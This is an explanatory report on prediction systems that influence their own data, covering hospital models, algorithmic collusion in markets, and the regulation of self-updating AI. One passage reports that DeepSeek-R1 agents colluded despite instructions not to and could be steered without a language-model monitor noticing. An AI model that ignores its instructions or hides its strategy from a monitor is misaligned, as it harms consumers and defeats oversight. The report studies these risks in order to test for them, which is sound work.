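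Some alarms have a simpler cause, such as a change in which patients a model is used on. Davis and colleagues tracked a model at Vanderbilt that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts in the next 30 days. In its first year, about 19 patients had to be screened for each one correctly identified. This figure jumped in February 2021, and the monthly median afterwards was 136. The cause was that the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients. The figure was still about 22 among the original kind of patients, so retraining or withdrawing the model because of the overall figure would have addressed the wrong problem.

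### Varying the prediction to measure its effect

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing a model's influence on outcomes before deploying it. The operator randomly gives each person in a sample one of two predictions and later compares the two groups' outcomes.

They also estimate how many people the test needs. If the outcome rates in the two groups are *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>, and *s* is their sum, the number per group is

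*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2(*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>)²),

where 3.84 is the usual threshold for a 5% error rate. For rates of 12% and 22%, *N* is about 108. However, this is the size at which a typical result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 220 people per group. For rates of 20% and 22%, it takes about 6,500.

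The researchers knew of no dataset collected for this purpose, so they used records from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had shown recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, the position affected clicks in the men's section but had no detectable effect in the women's. The effect in the men's section was tiny, and clicks were rare. The test detected this effect 52% of the time with samples of 100,000, but only 9% of the time with samples of 10,000.

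The test can also miss a large effect if alerts help some patients and harm others equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore say that in such settings a negative result doesn't prove that the model has no influence. The test takes longer when outcomes, such as loan defaults, take years to appear.

Random predictions would be dangerous in an emergency department, because doctors would see high scores for healthy patients and low scores for sick ones. Withholding some genuine alerts is safer and still makes it possible to measure the alerts' effects.

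### Using a moving threshold as an experiment

If a hospital can't withhold alerts at random, it can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who are otherwise nearly alike. A jump in outcomes at the threshold shows the alert's effect. This method, a regression-discontinuity design, normally requires a fixed model and a fixed threshold.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues extended it to models and thresholds that change:

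1. They calculate the score that each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold.
2. They estimate how outcomes depend on these scores, separately for treated and untreated patients.
3. They use both estimates to predict outcomes with and without treatment for patients near the current threshold. The difference is the effect of treatment.

A moving threshold can even help, because identical patients who arrive at different times may get different treatment and can then be compared directly.

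The team tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease, each with 3,000 patients. In the programme from the first section, where only the threshold changed, referral truly raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.7 percentage points. The method estimated 24.0 (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8). It was less precise when the model itself changed. In a scenario with regular recalibration, the true effect was 9.0 points and the estimate was 13.2 (3.9 to 22.5). Over 2,000 repeats of each scenario, the method's errors were smaller than those of four standard methods.

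The result applies only to patients near the threshold, so the very sick, for whom an alert may matter most, contribute little to it. The method also requires that staff not adjust a patient's data to push the score over the threshold, and that the hospital keep every old version of the model to recalculate the scores. Its biggest weakness for monitoring is the assumption that the mix of patients and their response to treatment stay the same throughout. It can separate the effect of treatment from the effects of updates, but an outside change could still make its results misleading. The evidence so far comes only from simulations.

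### How often to update

A model that is updated too rarely becomes outdated as medicine improves. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risks of heart surgery. Surgical results improved so fast that the score was soon out of date, but its successor appeared only in 2012, 13 years after the original. In the meantime, wrong predictions may have led to wrong decisions. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, point out that an old model can also miss a new disease such as Covid-19.

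Frequent updating creates more opportunities for bio-creep and for the retraining losses described earlier. Guan and colleagues also describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that trains on new cases gets worse at older ones, such as rare diseases. Developers can reduce this by mixing old cases into the new training data or by keeping important parts of the model fixed. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues warn that early or frequent updates can follow random noise. They recommend waiting before the first update, keeping changes small and limiting how often the model may change.

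The harm from rare updating is better documented than bio-creep, because EuroSCORE's errors affected predictions for real patients, while the evidence on bio-creep comes from simulations. But that may be partly because so few medical models update often.

Frequent updates are also harder to test. Suppose a hospital accepts a 5% risk per year of approving a worthless update. If it updates monthly, each test has a twelfth of the year's new patients and must meet the error limit of about 0.4% calculated earlier. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is almost five times as large as with one test a year. Letting tests run for several months helps but delays the updates. A model that updates after every patient has only the next patient to test each version on. Jenkins and colleagues therefore suggest validating the whole updating system instead of each version, by recording every prediction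 before the system learns from its outcome.

Many hospital models don't need to change that fast. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, in which models that predicted deaths stayed effective for more than a year. For such models, continuous monitoring with updates only when needed is the best of the options that Jenkins and colleagues compare. The hospital then has time to collect fresh test data and check whether the model's own success caused the alarm. It can still act at once after an abrupt change, such as new laboratory equipment.

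## Trading and pricing systems that learn from each other

In markets, rival systems learn how a new system behaves and adjust to it, which patients don't do with a hospital's new sepsis model. Trading systems also face a more basic feedback loop, because their own orders move the prices they later learn from.

### When a trader moves the price

Suppose a trading system has found a signal that a share is about to rise. A test on past prices shows an average gain of 8 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or $800 per million dollars. The test shows the same gain at any size, because past prices can't react to orders that nobody placed. In a real market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. If each million moves the price by 2 points against the trader, the results look like this:

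| Order | Profit in the test | Gain after price impact | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $800 | 6 points | $600 |
| $2 million | $1,600 | 4 points | $800 |
| $3 million | $2,400 | 2 points | $600 |
| $4 million | $3,200 | 0 points | $0 |
| $6 million | $4,800 | −4 points | −$2,400 |

The gain is gone at $4 million, and the best size is half that.

Learning from real trades reveals this cost but can create a new error. Suppose the signal is worthless, and the system buys $3 million of shares whenever it appears. Each purchase raises the price by about 6 points, so a model retrained on these trades will rate the signal as a good predictor of price rises. The firm can't collect the gain, because selling the shares pushes the price back down. The firm can detect the error by ignoring the signal on randomly chosen days and checking whether the price still rises.

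### When rivals adapt

Now suppose two firms have the same 8-point signal. If each buys $1 million, the price moves by 4 points and each firm earns $400. One firm tests a larger order of $1.5 million against its rival's past behaviour. The price would move by 5 points, so the firm would earn $450 and the rival $300.

The test is right on the first day, but the rival learns too, and its best response is to trade more. If the firms keep adjusting to each other, each ends up trading about $1.33 million and earning $356. The firm that expected to gain $50 has instead lost $44. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing only its own order.

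The firms could also learn that larger orders provoke the rival, and keep their orders at $1 million each. Together they would earn $800, as much as a single trader without competitors. Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms hold back as a cartel would, but without an agreement.

### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple algorithms can learn tacit collusion by trial and error. In the simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the prices from the period before. Competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and full collusion would roughly double the markup.

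Both firms use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. Here the table has 3,375 entries, one for each combination of the last two prices and the firm's next price. After every period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profits count. The algorithms choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often.

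The main result is the profit gain,

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0% under competition and 100% under full collusion. It settled between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings.

High profits alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the team forced one of them to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price as well (from 1.78 to about 1.54, for example), and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms without a memory, which can't punish a price cut, priced almost competitively.

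More competitors weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In the setting the team studied most closely, the profit gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues also paired trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A certifier who briefly tests one firm's algorithm against an unfamiliar opponent could therefore mistake it for a fairly competitive one, even if it colludes with its usual rival.

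### Traders that hold back

Online sellers can see each other's prices, but traders usually see only a market price, which also moves for reasons unrelated to their rivals' trades. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading algorithms that learn could still collude.

In each period of the simulation, two Q-learning traders are given an asset's true value and choose how much of it to trade. They can also use the price and true value from the previous period. Noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker, a dealer who sets the price and takes the other side of trades, sees the total of these orders but not who placed them. Other investors respond to the price but not to news.

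When there was little random trading, the traders learned to punish each other. They kept their orders small as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the asset's value. After a larger move, both traded aggressively for about two periods before holding back again. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and Δ was about 75%. (In the two-firm example, full collusion would raise profits by only 12.5%.) When the team hid the last price from the traders, the extra profit disappeared.

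When there was a lot of random trading, the traders couldn't detect each other's orders, but they still made extra profits because of a learning error. If a trader places a large order just as noise traders happen to buy the same asset, it loses a lot of money. Its algorithm then rates large orders as bad and stops trying them, so it never corrects the estimate. The bank with its ten trial loans kept its pessimistic errors for the same reason. If a large order gets lucky, the algorithm rates large orders too highly, but it repeats them and corrects the estimate. When both traders wrongly avoid large orders, they trade less and earn more.

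Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

The learning error should be easier to fix. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reproduced it in a similar market and removed it by also updating the values of orders that the algorithm hadn't placed. In their version, a trader that placed a larger order gained 23% of a normal period's profit, and its rival didn't react. A firm that discovers the error in its own system therefore has a good reason to correct it. Where rivals punish larger orders, a firm that trades more loses money.

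### Objections to the experiments

Learning in these simulations is very slow. With typical settings, the pricing algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if each period lasts five minutes. The trading algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per millisecond, this takes between six hours and 19 months, and no real market stays the same for 19 months.

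Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their algorithms in simulations first. Their experiment with new partners suggests that only part of this training would carry over. A better reply is that some algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method that could reach collusion within 50,000 periods, or about six months if each period lasts five minutes. But punishment made price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations, so the faster method was much less reliable at sustaining collusion.

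The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. When Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and price cuts were often profitable. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper discussed below, argues that real markets also have features that help collusion, such as stable competitors and predictable demand, so simple simulations probably understate the risk. That conclusion is too confident, given how much random entry weakened collusion.

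Results may also depend on the algorithm. Q-learning is an old method, though other methods have produced similar outcomes. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong on market makers that use deep reinforcement learning, in which the gap between their buying and selling prices settled above the competitive level.

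Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the traders have no agreement and no intent. The objection matters in competition law, which mostly targets agreements, but less for certification, because customers pay the same high price whether or not anyone intended it.

### Tests with language-model agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which agents built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion or competition without another language model detecting the difference in the agents' written reasoning. They propose requiring such agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets.

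Tran and Yu show why such tests can't rely on prices alone. They copy a running market, force one agent to cheat for one period in the copy, and compare the rival's response with its behaviour in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and the cheating agent drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still 1.81 in the original.

They trained a small language model to set prices against three kinds of rival:

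- Against a copy of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one.
- Against a rival that repeated its last price, it learned to keep prices high, but it never punished a price cut.
- Against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, this was enough to make cheating unprofitable.

When Tran and Yu paired the second and third kinds of agent with copies of themselves, both pairs earned about 96% of the possible gain from collusion. A regulator who saw only the profits couldn't tell that one pair would punish a cheater and the other wouldn't. The distinction affects the remedy because, if nobody punishes price cuts, a single new competitor can undercut the others and keep the profit.

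Most of the agents that Tran and Yu prompted but didn't train had no collusive strategy. Only one of nine pricing agents punished price cuts, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. High prices from a language model may therefore reflect a crude habit, such as adding a fixed markup. A firm can find such a habit by testing its own agent.

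Using different models doesn't guarantee competition either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, in a simulated market for 30 rounds. Groups of sellers that ran on different models didn't always collude less than groups that shared one. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), reports that the sellers colluded much more when they could message each other, and that regulatory oversight reduced collusion. It also notes that most evidence on such questions comes from simulations, and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

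### Similar models acting alike

Similar models can move a market even if they never respond to each other. Suppose 100 firms each misread a news report and trade $1 million because of it, and each $1 million of net buying or selling moves the price by 0.02%. If their errors are independent, some firms buy and others sell, leaving a net trade of typically about $10 million, which moves the price by 0.2%. If all 100 use the same model and make the same error, they trade $100 million in one direction and move the price by 2%. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that a market that copes well with random errors may not cope with shared ones.

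Several central bankers warned about AI trading agents in 2026. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that price swings could get worse if many agents respond in the same way at once, and that regulators might need new rules for them (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of the risk of traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). The same month, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned of collusion and threats to liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's November assessment also examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information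 (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

These concerns are still hypothetical. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are still studying whether AI agents herd at all, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that human traders think fully autonomous agents are "a long way off", though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

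Narrower learning systems are already in use. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. A shared error also doesn't require full autonomy, since 100 human traders who follow one model's advice can cause the same 2% move.

### What controls on automated trading can limit

Most controls on automated trading are designed to stop one firm's system from running out of control. US rules make brokers check orders before they reach an exchange, and EU rules also require firms to test their algorithms and to be able to shut them down. The main controls are:

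- **Pre-trade limits**, which block orders that are too large, too far from the current price or beyond the firm's credit limit.
- **Testing duties**, under which a firm must try out an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and check that it can handle heavy traffic.
- **Kill functions**, which cancel all of a firm's open orders at once.

Trading firms need automatic limits on their total positions. In 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Such a limit could have stopped the losses much sooner.

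A kill function doesn't limit losses by itself, because it cancels orders but doesn't sell what the firm already owns. Suppose a firm may hold at most $10 million in shares, and a loss of $50,000 triggers its kill function. If the firm holds the maximum and the price suddenly drops by 3%, it loses $300,000. The position limit bounds the loss at $10 million times the percentage fall in price.

These limits suit learning systems because, like the fixed checker for an insulin pump, they don't learn, so they still apply even when the trading system updates itself every minute. But they restrict only what one firm does. A maximum order size, for example, won't stop a trader from colluding by placing smaller orders.

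Controls can make a joint problem worse even when each one works as designed. Suppose 100 firms each own $1 million of the same share, and each has a rule to sell if the price falls by 0.5%. A firm that tests this rule alone correctly finds that its sale moves the price by only 0.02%. But if the price does fall by 0.5%, all 100 firms sell, which pushes it down by another 2%.

Market-wide controls deal with such crashes more directly. Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is exploring kill switches for AI trading. A pause gives people time to find out what went wrong, but it comes only after prices have started to fall. It also doesn't prevent collusion, which can keep prices steady for years.

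To find collusion, someone has to test the firms' systems together. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand firms' pricing algorithms and run them in a simulated copy of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. Given what happened when trained algorithms were paired with new partners, the authority would need the actual rivals' systems, with everything they had learned by then. It could then force one of them to cut its price, as Tran and Yu did, and see whether the others punish it. No firm can run this test alone, because it doesn't have its competitors' software. A certificate issued before launch can't replace the test, because two systems that compete at first may learn to collude later.

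## What regulators require of systems that keep learning

A regulator can't test a version that doesn't exist yet. It can decide which parts of a learning system must stay the same, which changes the maker may plan in advance, who checks them, and whether anyone has to ask how the system affects its own data. Medicine, banking and aviation have settled these questions very differently:

| Regime | What stays fixed | Changes agreed in advance | Who checks an update | Effect on the system's own data |
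|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices with a change plan | Intended use, update methods and pass marks | Those listed in the plan | The maker, under a plan that FDA reviewed | No direct question |
| High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act | The limits in the maker's technical file | Those set out at the first assessment | The maker, within those limits | A duty to limit feedback from biased outputs |
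| Bank models in the US and UK | Whatever the bank's own policy fixes | Up to the bank | Bank staff independent of the developers | General checks on data |
| Aircraft systems under European guidance | The trained model | None during operation | The aviation authority | Limited, because the model doesn't learn in service |

### The three parts of a change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), approved with a medical device, lists changes the maker may later make without a new application. FDA introduced the idea in its 2019 discussion paper. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law only in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. FDA finalized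 its guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

In the 2024 text, FDA asks for three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or a person will release them, and whether all customers will get the same version.
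2. The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks.
3. The *impact assessment* compares each changed version with the original device, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care alarm that sounds when vital signs suggest a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A new version that passes the plan's tests can go straight to hospitals. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker can't market this ability without a new application, because it is a new use and the plan contains no test for it.

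Some of FDA's requests address problems caused by testing many updates in a row. FDA asks the maker to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it, which limits gradual decline. It also asks how the maker will keep its developers from learning too much about test patients whose data they use repeatedly, and whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update.

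A version that fails its test stays off the market, but the maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. FDA should watch these repeats closely, since a maker that always finds an unrelated cause gets another chance to pass by luck.

The plans are optional. If FDA and the maker can't agree on one, FDA may authorize the device without it (Al-Faruque, 2024, *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*). But if a maker has a plan and departs from it, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" and US law prohibits its sale.

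### Continuous updates in theory and in practice

FDA is willing to consider plans for continuous, automatic updates. In a January 2025 webinar, transcribed as FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the agency's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance covers continuously learning devices. FDA suggests that makers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying.

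FDA may consider such a plan without approving it, and the rest of the guidance fits periodic releases much better. The guidance assumes that the maker has a finished version to test on separate data and time to tell users what has changed. The maker of a model that updates after every patient has neither. FDA has cleared devices that adjust themselves to each user, such as the iLet insulin pump, but the iLet's learning rule was fixed and had been tested in a trial.

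Few makers have plans of any kind. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. The share among all authorized AI devices is probably lower, since many of them predate the guidance. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* counts over 1,247 authorized AI devices by mid-2025. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), Dabek and colleagues also found in a research letter that most makers don't use the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity".

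Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its authorized plan let the maker replace one locked model with another, with no learning between updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under this plan. The maker retrained the model and tested it on separate patients. The maker had to show that the new version met the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

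The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports change plans, but UK device law doesn't formally provide for them yet, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. China doesn't allow a device to learn while in use.

### FDA's 2026 questions about generative AI

In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same question, so they are harder to test than a risk score. FDA is asking for comments on the paper and stresses on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper sets no policy.

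The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For testing before approval, it borrows from the way doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, such as "shadow deployment", like the first stage planned for the AI Clinician.

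Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists three ways a device can change after approval. The maker can update it, the model can keep evolving, or an outside company can update the foundation model, the general-purpose model the device is built on. FDA is considering a range of controls, from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorization before each change, with change plans as one option in between.

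Updates by an outside company are hard to cover in such a plan, because the device maker doesn't choose them and may not know about them. FDA asks how makers should detect them. It also proposes that a foundation model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their applications.

The most important question for learning systems is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered this trade in general guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz adds that under current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release. A model that changes continuously, or whose performance drifts without any design change, may never trigger them.

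The trade is risky for a system that influences its own data, because this feedback loop distorts the records used to monitor the system. FDA's suggestions include repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of the device's outputs, and watching for declining performance. The standard tests and shadow deployment avoid the loop, but neither shows how the device affects patients. Clinicians can judge whether advice was sensible when the device gave it, regardless of what happened next. Only a comparison with patients who didn't get the advice can show its effect, so FDA could make the trade safer by requiring a hold-out group wherever that is ethical.

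FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device firms. In one of the business comments, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two risk scales but wants FDA to refine them. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, so its concern about investment is unsurprising, but it also asks FDA to consider clinicians' experience and oversight.

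Covington expects that formal policy may be months or years away. FDA took more than five years to get from its 2019 paper to final guidance on change plans. The agency has already linked continuous learning in generative models to uncertainty about their performance over time, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. Makers must also take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk systems include most systems that score individuals' credit and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body.

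Article 15 clearly covers a lender whose model wrongly rates young self-employed people as bad risks, refuses them all and retrains on everyone else. Whether it covers the sepsis model with the 15% threshold is less clear. That model's 22% prediction was correct, so it wasn't biased in the ordinary sense, but it led doctors to give antibiotics, which lowered the recorded risk to 12% and misled the next model. A narrow reading of the article would exclude this loop. A maker that sells a locked model and trains a successor every few years could also argue that its product doesn't "continue to learn". Regulators can and should close both gaps by reading the article broadly, because the harm to patients is the same.

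Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, changes that the maker defined at the first assessment and described in the technical file don't count as substantial. This resembles a US change plan but is far less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely the maker must define the changes. The Act's idea of a substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device rules, so the maker of a medical system has to satisfy two sets of rules that define change differently.

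Who carries out the assessment depends on the product. Medical devices go to a notified body, an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess products. The maker of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system, which does not meet the definition of certification given at the start because no independent body has to accept the evidence.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for credit scoring and in August 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives some makers a reason to stop improving old products.

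### Banks check their own models

A bank can usually update an ordinary credit model without asking a regulator first. Supervisors instead expect it to manage "model risk", the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In the US, the main guidance was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers other machine-learning models. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

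Both regimes rely on people who didn't build the model to validate it. These validators check it before use, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and review it again after important changes. Neither regime bans models that update themselves. In 2021, US regulators asked banks how they handle AI that updates on its own.

The difficulty is deciding when a self-updating model has changed enough to need another review. Suppose a bank revalidates its fraud model whenever a single update moves the average score by more than one percentage point. Daily updates of 0.1 points in the same direction would add up to three points in a month without triggering a review. The bank can prevent this by comparing each day's model with the last version its validators approved, as the FDA asks device makers to compare a modified device with the original.

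Hidden outcomes are a bigger gap, because a lender can check predictions against repayments only for the loans it made. At Monedo, checking only those loans overstated the model's AUROC by about 0.12. The general duty to use suitable data gives validators a reason to ask about refused applicants, but they have to think of asking. They also work for the bank, which has to pay for any loans it makes at random to learn whether those applicants would repay.

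### Aviation freezes the model

European aviation guidance is the strictest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning excludes systems that keep learning in operation and covers only models that engineers train and freeze before approval. The agency's November 2025 proposal for formal rules builds on that guidance.

Airlines can still benefit from new data without letting the model learn during flight. An aircraft can record what its cameras see, and engineers can use the recordings to train a better model on the ground. The new version then goes through approval.

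Freezing a model does less harm in aviation than it would in medicine. A runway looks much the same from one year to the next, whereas new treatments can make a risk score outdated. The feedback is also weaker, because a model's estimate of where a runway is doesn't change the runway. And with permitted error rates around one in a billion, even a very small chance of a bad update is unacceptable. A hospital that copied the aviation rule would avoid harmful retraining, but it would also keep using a score like EuroSCORE long after surgery had improved.

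### Do change plans hold back useful learning?

A change plan covers only changes that someone thought of beforehand, and FDA advises makers to include only a limited number of specific ones. A system that learns well will sometimes learn something outside its plan. Critics of these plans can point to the intensive-care alarm, whose maker found an unexpected improvement and had to apply again.

Plans should be compared with having no plan, in which case the maker would need a new application for every significant change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgical society's white paper, makes this case and warns that useful improvements could reach patients late without well-designed plans. The alarm example is also a weaker objection than it seems, because FDA has good reason to review the device again. An alarm that predicts instability gives doctors time to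 prevent it, which strengthens the feedback loop.

Low use of the plans doesn't show that they are too restrictive, because some makers may have no updates to offer and others may find that writing a plan costs more than filing an occasional new application.

The criticism applies more strongly to hospitals that build their own models and have no regulatory staff. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Such hospitals are well placed to handle feedback loops because they can record who saw a score and keep some patients outside the model's influence. Hospitals that do both could reasonably face lighter rules.

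### Do change plans approve updates on spoiled evidence?

The opposite and more serious criticism is that even a plan with strict pass marks can approve a harmful update if the device has already changed the records that the maker uses for the test.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model flags 2,000 of 10,000 patients. Half of those flagged are so ill that 50% develop sepsis even with early treatment. The other half have a 22% risk, which early antibiotics cut to 2%. The 8,000 patients without a flag also have a 2% risk. The maker retrains the model on the hospital's records, and the new version flags only the 1,000 sickest patients. It then tests both versions on records like these:

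| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged, out of 680 | 520 (76.5%) | 500 (73.5%) |
| False alarms | 1,480 | 500 |

The new version loses three points of sensitivity and removes two thirds of the false alarms. If the plan follows the pattern of FDA's alarm example and allows a loss of up to five points, the update passes, and the test is large enough to make the result statistically sound. After the release, 1,000 patients no longer get early antibiotics, and 220 of them develop sepsis instead of 20.

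If antibiotics had cut the risk only to 12%, sensitivity in the test would have fallen from 79.5% to 64.1%, and the update would have failed. A harmful update therefore passes more easily when the treatment works better. Comparing the new version with the original device doesn't help, because the maker scores both on the same records.

Testing on records from before the launch would reveal the problem, because on those the current version would catch 82% of cases and the new one only 57%. But FDA asks makers how they will supplement or replace older data so that tests reflect current patients and care. Updating the data is normally good practice, but here it could lead the maker to discard the only data that would have led it to stop the update.

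FDA reviewers assessing these plans are free to ask whether the device influenced the test data. The 2024 guidance has no question about this, but a reviewer who knows about feedback loops could raise it under the existing questions about bias in new data, changes in clinical practice, or errors that the device and the reference diagnosis share. The outcome therefore depends on the reviewer, and FDA could easily add the question to the guidance.

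The problem doesn't affect all devices equally. Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were for devices that the FDA's radiology panel reviewed. Software that looks for a tumour on a scan doesn't change whether the tumour is there, although a patient whose scan looks clear may never have the biopsy that would prove the software wrong.

Monitoring after release should also detect the faulty sepsis update, since sensitivity would fall to 57%, but only after patients have been harmed. Clean test data would prevent that harm, but collecting them may not fit easily into a plan. Aneesh Deoras of FDA said in the webinar that a change requiring the type of clinical study that needs FDA's advance permission would probably be too significant for a plan. Withholding sepsis alerts at random might well require such a study.

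The maker has easier options, such as keeping its pre-launch test set alongside newer data or testing updates at hospitals that don't use the product yet. For any device that guides treatment, FDA could require every plan to state how many test cases the device could not have influenced, and to report the results for those cases separately.
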